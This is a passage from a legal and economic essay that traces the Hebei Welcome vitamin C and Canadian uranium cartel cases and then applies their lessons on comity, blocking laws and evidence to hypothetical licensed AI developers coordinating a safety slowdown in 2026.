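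China's Ministry of Commerce supported the defendants in a 2006 brief, the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court. The ministry said that the chamber acted under its authority and that exporters had to coordinate. But China had told the World Trade Organization that it gave up its export administration of vitamin C in 2002.

The trial judge rejected the defence. Three manufacturers settled for a total of $33.5 million. In March 2013 a jury found the remaining manufacturer, Hebei Welcome, and its parent company liable for $54.1 million. After trebling the damages and adjusting for settlements and legal fees, the court entered judgment for about $147.8 million.

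The Second Circuit overturned the judgment in 2016, holding that it had to accept the ministry's account of Chinese law if the account was reasonable. On 14 June 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It ruled that a court should give a foreign government's statement respectful consideration but need not treat it as conclusive, according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*. The Congressional Research Service's *Who Interprets Foreign Law in U.S. Federal Courts?* notes that lower courts had been divided on the question.

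Under the 2018 ruling, judges weighing a foreign government's statement about its own law should consider how clear and well supported it is, why the government made it, and what authority the official had. They should also consider how transparent the country's legal system is and whether the government has said something different before. The justices did not decide whether Chinese law had required the price-fixing (Howe, 2018, *Opinion analysis*).

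In August 2021 the Second Circuit dismissed the case again, by two votes to one. This time Judge Nardini examined the Chinese rules himself and used the ministry's statements only as support. He concluded that the rules, taken at face value, required manufacturers to coordinate both minimum and market prices, so they could not obey the laws of both countries.

Nardini distinguished this conflict from foreign state compulsion. A company that claims compulsion must generally show that it risked serious punishment. For comity, he thought it enough that the foreign law required the conduct, even if officials enforced it loosely or the companies profited from obeying. Among the other factors he weighed, the foreseeable harm to American buyers counted against dismissal. But the companies were Chinese and met in China, the case was likely to damage relations with China, and the United States would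 expect a Chinese court to excuse American companies in the same position.

In dissent, Judge Wesley pointed out a gap in this reasoning. An executive of one manufacturer had testified that nobody outside the company ordered it to charge more than $3.35. In Wesley's view, any agreement on a higher price was the companies' own choice. They could also have resigned from the chamber's vitamin C committee and set their own prices above the minimum. Even if the law did require them to agree on the minimum, he would have let the buyers recover damages based on what they paid above it.

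Wesley has the better argument about market prices. The majority conceded that the seal seemed to enforce only the minimum, and it had to infer a wider duty from general instructions to "coordinate". The law review article *Divined Comity* also criticises the ruling on legal and policy grounds, and proposes that courts ask the executive branch whether it thinks a true conflict exists.

### Would Canada's 1972 directions qualify?

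Canada's directions would probably create a true conflict under the majority's reasoning, but only for part of what the Canadian producers did.

| | Canada, from August 1972 | China, from 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules required | Minimum prices and shares of sales | A minimum price; judges disagreed about anything more |
| How officials enforced them | By refusing an export permit | By withholding the seal that customs required |
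| Sales to the United States | Exempt | Covered |
| Official statement that weakens the defence | Trudeau told Parliament in 1977 that the claim of compulsion was "spurious" | China told the World Trade Organization that it had given up export administration of vitamin C |

The cabinet approved Johannesburg terms that included the surcharge on middlemen. The defence would therefore be strongest against one of Westinghouse's most concrete complaints, that Club members charged it more than other buyers for uranium going to other countries.

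Like a claim of compulsion, it would not cover what the producers agreed before August 1972 or the alleged bargain with American producers. It also would not cover prices above the minimum that producers agreed among themselves.

Rio Algom and two other producers had asked for the regulation, which would probably weaken a comity defense less than it would weaken a claim of compulsion. Nardini considered the Chinese companies' own desire for higher prices largely irrelevant, but he was not deciding a case in which companies had requested the law they later relied on.

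Wesley's approach would be less favourable to the producers. He relied on a Supreme Court decision that landlords do not conspire merely by obeying the same rent control law. On that view, a Canadian producer could have charged the official minimum, accepted its official share and stayed away from the Club. The producers could answer that the Club's bidding rules required members to share enquiries and lose bids on purpose when it was another group's turn, which no company could do alone. This would depend on whether the Canadian directions enforced those rules as well as the prices and quotas.

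Even with a true conflict, the other factors would favour dismissal less clearly than they did for vitamin C. Gulf's parent company was American. The surcharge on middlemen fell mainly on American companies, which is better evidence of intent to harm them than anything Nardini found. The Justice Department also prosecuted Gulf, whereas Nardini noted that it had not prosecuted the vitamin C companies. Rio Algom and Denison, Canadian companies with no American parent, would have had a better chance of dismissal.

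### Blocking laws in 2025 and 2026

Since the 1990s, governments have used blocking laws mostly against American sanctions. The European Union's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies from complying with certain American laws on Cuba and Iran, bars courts from enforcing judgments based on them, and lets companies sue to recover their losses. The European Commission extended it in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU, alongside the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. Canada strengthened its 1985 Act in 1996 in response to the same American law on Cuba. These laws remained in force in 2025. Their main tools resemble those that governments developed in the uranium and shipping disputes.

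China has made the largest recent change. On 13 April 2026 it published rules against foreign jurisdiction it considers unlawful (Xinhua, *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction*, 2026; unofficial translation in Geopolitechs, *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*). If the justice authorities declare a foreign measure improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. A Chinese company that has to comply with the measure can apply for an exemption. Anyone who disobeys a prohibition order risks fines and limits on trade, data transfers and travel.

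The rules also let Chinese citizens and companies sue anyone who harms them by carrying out a banned measure. A Chinese company could, for instance, sue a supplier that cut it off to comply with foreign sanctions. This goes further than British clawback, which lets a defendant sue only the party that won the damages. If other Chinese laws have different provisions on antitrust matters, those provisions apply instead.

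The foreign governments in the uranium cases objected to the effects test in principle, whereas China objects only to particular foreign measures. China itself claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection with China.

China began to use its powers almost at once. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, the commerce ministry followed the new rules with its first blocking order against American sanctions. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) describes two uses of the rules against the European Union. In May the justice ministry declared an EU investigation of Nuctech, a maker of security scanners, unlawful. In August it did the same for the European Commission's investigation of a bid by the e-commerce company JD.com for the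 German retailer Ceconomy, and forbade anyone to comply with the investigation or assist it.

JD.com's position resembles Gulf's in the 1970s. If JD.com answers the Commission's questions without an exemption from China, it risks punishment there, and if it refuses, it may lose the acquisition. Gulf never obtained Canada's consent, so JD.com's best hope is that China will be more willing than Canada was to grant an exemption.

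## What the uranium case suggests about licensed AI developers

Suppose several governments decide that the most capable AI systems are too dangerous to leave to open competition. Each licenses one or two companies to build them, and all the governments apply the same limits on training. The companies meet regularly to compare plans and agree on technical standards. After a while they also use the meetings to fix prices or divide up customers, and their governments approve or ignore it.

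No group of governments runs such a licensing scheme, but company leaders and employees proposed several parts of one in the second half of 2026. A single cartel from the 1970s offers little evidence of how likely collusion would be. It is more useful for finding where a licensing scheme could go wrong.

### Proposals and lawsuits in 2026

Under some of the proposals, governments would set the limits. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI replied that it hoped to contribute, alongside other labs, to work led by the government, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace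 the Frontier*. The statement carries little antitrust risk by itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that competitors may lobby the government together.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside each company, and it would let the government block risky training. A speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. A company can impose such a limit on itself without making an agreement with its rivals, and *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

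In the same essay, Amodei again called for the United States to try to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Any such agreement would be between governments rather than companies.

Antitrust risk is greater when companies coordinate with one another. In September Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposed that leading developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally challenging without government support, and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work.

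Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in California, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They seek to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his proposal and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

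Unlike Westinghouse, these subscribers bought directly from the companies they are suing, so the rule against claims by indirect purchasers should not stop them. But their evidence of an agreement looks much weaker than the Club's minutes and price lists. A court would want to know what each company had committed to do, and a public expression of support may not amount to a commitment. The subscribers would also have to show how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, which is harder to estimate than a competitive price for uranium. No ruling in the case is known.

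The companies made a more definite agreement on 29 September, when the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies committed to internal controls, checks on those controls, outside auditors and board oversight. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, though the accord creates no legal requirement.

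People disagree about whether such meetings need an exemption from antitrust law. Earlier in 2026, senators tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley said in September that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to hold safety talks without one.

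Guidance from regulators would be a smaller step than an exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic had asked for such guidance by late 2025, and argues that developers could avoid a race to the bottom by working together, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny holds them back. In 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration among competitors. The International Center for Law & Economics asked them to restore an old safe harbour for collaborators that together hold no more than 20% of a market. Licensed developers would almost certainly hold more than that, so the safe harbour would do little for them.

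### Customers outside the agreement

The United States took no part in the Club, but its members were sued over it in American courts. Under an international licensing scheme, most countries would be in much the same position as the United States was, because their citizens would buy AI services from foreign licensees under rules their governments had not helped to write. Even without treble damages, a customer country could retaliate by fining the developers or restricting their services.

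Westinghouse also has a plausible counterpart in the many software companies that buy access to an AI model and resell it inside their own products, sometimes for a fixed subscription, while the model's developer sells competing products directly. If licensed developers agreed to charge resellers more than final customers, they could take the resellers' business, much as the Club tried to keep reactor makers from undercutting its members. A reseller that had promised low prices for years ahead would risk large losses.

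### Encouragement without an order

Trump called the September accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His support is similar to the encouragement Australian ministers gave their uranium companies in 1972, and much weaker than Canada's directions. The accord concerns safety controls, and there is no sign that the companies have used it to discuss prices. If they did, Trump's support would give them very little legal protection.

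Decades before the uranium cases, the Supreme Court largely settled whether unofficial government approval protects companies from antitrust liability. In the 1930s, oil companies bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known of the programme and approved it. The Court held in United States v. Socony-Vacuum (1940) that unofficial approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a specific procedure for obtaining immunity.

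Political support can also disappear before the legal risk does. Canada charged its uranium producers almost nine years after ordering them to follow the Club's terms. Private plaintiffs normally have four years to bring a US federal antitrust suit, and prosecutors have five. The next president will take office in January 2029, well within both periods for anything the companies did in September 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

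### Limits that reveal rivals' plans

AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma over safety, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by pressing ahead while the others hold back. Uranium producers had the same problem with prices, since each gained by undercutting the rest. A slowdown therefore needs many of the same mechanisms as a cartel, including a way to detect cheating. The Club relied on its secretary, André Petit, to do this.

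Whoever enforced a limit on training would have to know the size and date of each company's planned training runs. A rival with the same information could predict when new products would arrive and how good they would be. It could then delay its own release or hold its price until it had to respond.

In a speech about exchanges of this kind, Doha Mekki, then a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, said the Supreme Court considers the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. A licensing scheme would raise concern on both counts because it would limit the number of competitors by law and have them report their future plans.

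Combining the licensees' figures before sharing them would only partly hide each company's plans. If a regulator published three licensees' total planned training compute as 100 units, a company planning 40 would know that its two rivals planned 60 between them. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, asked regulators to restore an antitrust safety zone from 1996 health-care guidelines and to give more protection to data that companies aggregate, anonymise or share late. The 1996 zone covered surveys that used data more than three months old from at least five providers, so three licensees would be too few to qualify.

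Evaluators could become another channel for passing information between developers. Amodei wants outside organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, to have employee-like access inside each developer. Someone who worked at several developers would know as much about their plans as Petit knew about the uranium producers' sales. There is no evidence that any evaluator has passed on such information. Petit shared what he knew because that was his job, so the terms of an evaluator's appointment would matter a great deal.

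### Secret documents and exposed assets

Governments would have a better reason to keep records secret than Canada had in 1976. The record of a safety meeting might include details of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a bank, which no court should publish. But the same record could also include a discussion of prices. Canada's regulations covered nearly every document about uranium marketing from a four-year period, and a law that kept all records of the licensees' meetings secret could hide collusion just as thoroughly. If one licensee were Chinese, China's rules of April 2026 could also forbid it to answer a foreign court.

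Some evidence would probably come out anyway, as the Club's papers did. On election night in 2026, Senator Ed Markey wrote that Democrats would have to "plant new forests" for the subpoenas they would print.

Where a developer owns property would matter as much as it did for RTZ, whose American subsidiaries kept it within reach of the Chicago court. Most leading AI developers are American, so they could not refuse to appear in an American lawsuit as the nine uranium companies did. Foreign courts might find less to seize, because a developer can serve a country from data centres elsewhere and own almost nothing there except the money its customers owe it.

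### A worked example

Suppose states A, B and C each license one AI developer. In a public order, each state prohibits training runs above 10^27 arithmetic operations and requires its developer to report planned runs to a joint committee. Customers in a fourth state, D, buy 125 million units of AI access a year at $10 each. A unit is a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The three licensees supply 100 million units, and other companies supply 25 million with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After a committee meeting, the licensees agree to charge customers in D $12 a unit. The figures are invented.

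Whether the agreement pays depends on the other suppliers, as it did for uranium. If the elasticity of total demand is −0.3 and the open-weight suppliers also raise their price to $12, the 20% increase cuts total purchases by 6%, to 117.5 million units. If the open-weight suppliers' supply elasticity is 0.5, they expand output by 10%, to 27.5 million units. The licensees sell the remaining 90 million, and their revenue rises from $1 billion to $1.08 billion.

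If the outsiders' elasticity is 5, they double their sales to 50 million units. The licensees are left with 67.5 million, and their revenue falls to $810 million. Their profit also falls unless each unit costs more than about $5.85 to serve.

A uranium mine takes years to open, but a company can offer an open-weight model as soon as it has the chips to run it. Price-fixing by licensed developers therefore seems more likely to fail for tasks that open models do well. It is more likely to succeed where the licensed systems are much better, or where governments have restricted open models on safety grounds, so a rule written to prevent misuse could make price-fixing profitable.

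In the first outcome, customers could sue in D, whose law allows treble damages. The developers would argue that the training cap itself raised prices by delaying cheaper and better models. If the price would have reached $11 with the cap alone, the agreement caused only half of the increase.

| | The cap had no effect on price | The cap alone would have raised the price to $11 |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharge per unit | $2 | $1 |
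| Loss on 90 million units | $180 million | $90 million |
| After trebling | $540 million | $270 million |

The orders would be a good defence for the cap and the reports, but they did not mention prices. The developers could have obeyed both their own governments and D's antitrust law, so under the U.S. Supreme Court's approach in Hartford Fire, a court in D would find no conflict that required it to defer to those governments.

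Suppose state A had also made the $12 minimum a condition of its licence. A's developer might escape liability, while B's and C's developers would not, even though all three did the same thing. Under joint and several liability, either B's or C's developer could have to pay the whole award.

The court would need the committee's minutes, which A, B and C might withhold for security reasons. A judge in D could then enter a default judgment, as the New Mexico court did. The developers might lose the case even if the alleged conversation took only a few minutes of an otherwise legitimate meeting, or never happened.

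Even if the developers owned nothing in D, the court might order their customers to pay the court instead of the developers. The developers earn $1.08 billion a year there, so six months of payments would cover the larger award. A blocking statute in A, B or C could not easily prevent this.

The developers could respond by cutting D off. Utilities often held years of uranium in reserve, but D could not stockpile a service that runs on the developers' computers. Its government might therefore hesitate before letting its courts collect. A customer state could have a strong legal claim against AI developers but a weaker bargaining position than the United States had over uranium.

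### How AI differs from uranium

Ordinary price-fixing should be harder to sustain among licensed AI developers than it was among uranium producers. Yellowcake from Ontario has the same use as yellowcake from Namibia, whereas AI services differ in quality, speed and reliability, and developers change them every few months. A licensee could keep to an agreed price and still win customers by offering a better model or more generous usage limits. The Club prevented similar concessions with rules on payment terms and quantities, but an AI cartel would need far more rules.

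Licensed developers would find it easier to agree on the pace of improvement than on prices, because they can all measure a waiting period in days and a training limit in arithmetic operations. If they did collude, they might be more likely to delay better products than to raise prices. The California subscribers are making a claim of this kind but have not yet proved it.

The leading AI developers are American, which reverses the politics of the 1970s. In the uranium cases, American plaintiffs sued both foreign and American producers, and foreign governments objected. In a dispute over AI, a foreign court might pursue American developers, and the US government might complain that the court was ignoring American policy. Australia, Britain and Canada would remember how American judges treated the same complaint from them. In American courts, American developers could not claim that a foreign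 government had compelled them to follow American rules, so they would need protection from Congress or a clear federal order.

A scheme limited to American companies may also be too small for its purpose. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, gives a detailed proposal for states to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current AI. If such an agreement left a few American and Chinese companies with special permissions, its members would include two governments with strong secrecy laws and little trust in each other.

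The most important difference is purpose. The Club wanted higher prices, whereas people who want to slow AI development hope to prevent disasters, and the policy is meant to slow progress. A test based only on whether an agreement restricts output therefore cannot distinguish a good slowdown from a bad one.

American courts have nevertheless been unsympathetic to private agreements defended on safety grounds. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that a defendant could not justify a restraint of trade by claiming that competition itself was harmful. If a slowdown in AI development is worth having, this ruling is a strong reason for governments to impose it openly.

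A sincere concern for safety can coincide with commercial interest. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race, and a limit that applies to everyone tends to preserve the leader's position. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. But Anthropic accepted its 14-day wait and its embedded evaluators without any promise from its rivals, which is hard to explain as an attempt to form a cartel. The uranium case suggests looking at what companies ask for besides the limit. In a single letter, John Proud asked Australian ministers for orderly marketing and a ban on exports by newcomers.

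### Choices for a licensing scheme

Nobody has tried the following measures on AI developers, and the case for them is an inference from what went wrong with uranium.

Governments could publish each limit as a binding order before the companies discuss how to meet it. Canada's directions came too late to cover the producers' earlier meetings. With a public order, companies would know what they had to do, and customers could see what the companies had added to it. But giving the companies a stronger defence would weaken the remedy for anyone the limit harms. People trying to evade the limit would also learn from a published threshold how far they can go, and governments may be slow to revise an order when the technology changes.

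The orders should be narrow. They could cover training, testing and security, and state that ordinary antitrust law still applies to prices, customers and territories. However, some safety measures resemble collusion. If one developer bans a user who tried to design a weapon, the others should probably hear about it, yet a shared list of banned customers looks like a boycott. A regulator would have to approve such lists, and dangerous users might find another supplier while the regulator decided.

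Congress already has a model for joint safety research that falls between a full antitrust exemption and none. Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, companies can notify the government of a research venture. Courts must then weigh the venture's benefits as well as its harms, and a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss. Extending these protections to AI safety standards would reduce the fear of treble damages, but it would also weaken the deterrent. The Act probably would not protect a promise by each company to limit its own development, so such a limit would still need a government order.

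Companies could send their training plans to a regulator and never to one another. The regulator would need enough technical staff to judge the plans itself, and would become an attractive target for spies. Supervision by officials is not enough, since Canadian officials attended the Club's meetings and helped it work. A competition authority with no responsibility for the industry's success should have access to the same meetings and records as the regulator. It should also be able to object if licensing rules keep out qualified newcomers, even though each additional developer adds to the risk of an accident.

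Customer states could become parties to the agreement, with a right to see the rules in advance and challenge their commercial effects. The governments that sponsored the Club talked mainly to other producers, after buyers' governments had declined to help stabilise the market. Customer states might also decline, or might press for faster and cheaper access at the expense of safety. Each new party would also lengthen negotiations and make secrets harder to keep. A separate council for commercial questions would reduce the risk of leaks, but its members would have to accept that they could not see everything.

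Finally, the parties could settle access to evidence before any dispute arises. A licence could require the developer to keep pricing records apart from security records and to give the pricing records to competition authorities in any member state. A small panel with security clearance could examine disputed files and remove only the dangerous material. Developers would risk exposing trade secrets, and their staff might speak less frankly about safety if they expected lawyers to read the minutes. A government could still refuse to cooperate once its own companies were in trouble, but the panel could at least tell the court that the missing documents existed and whether they concerned prices.
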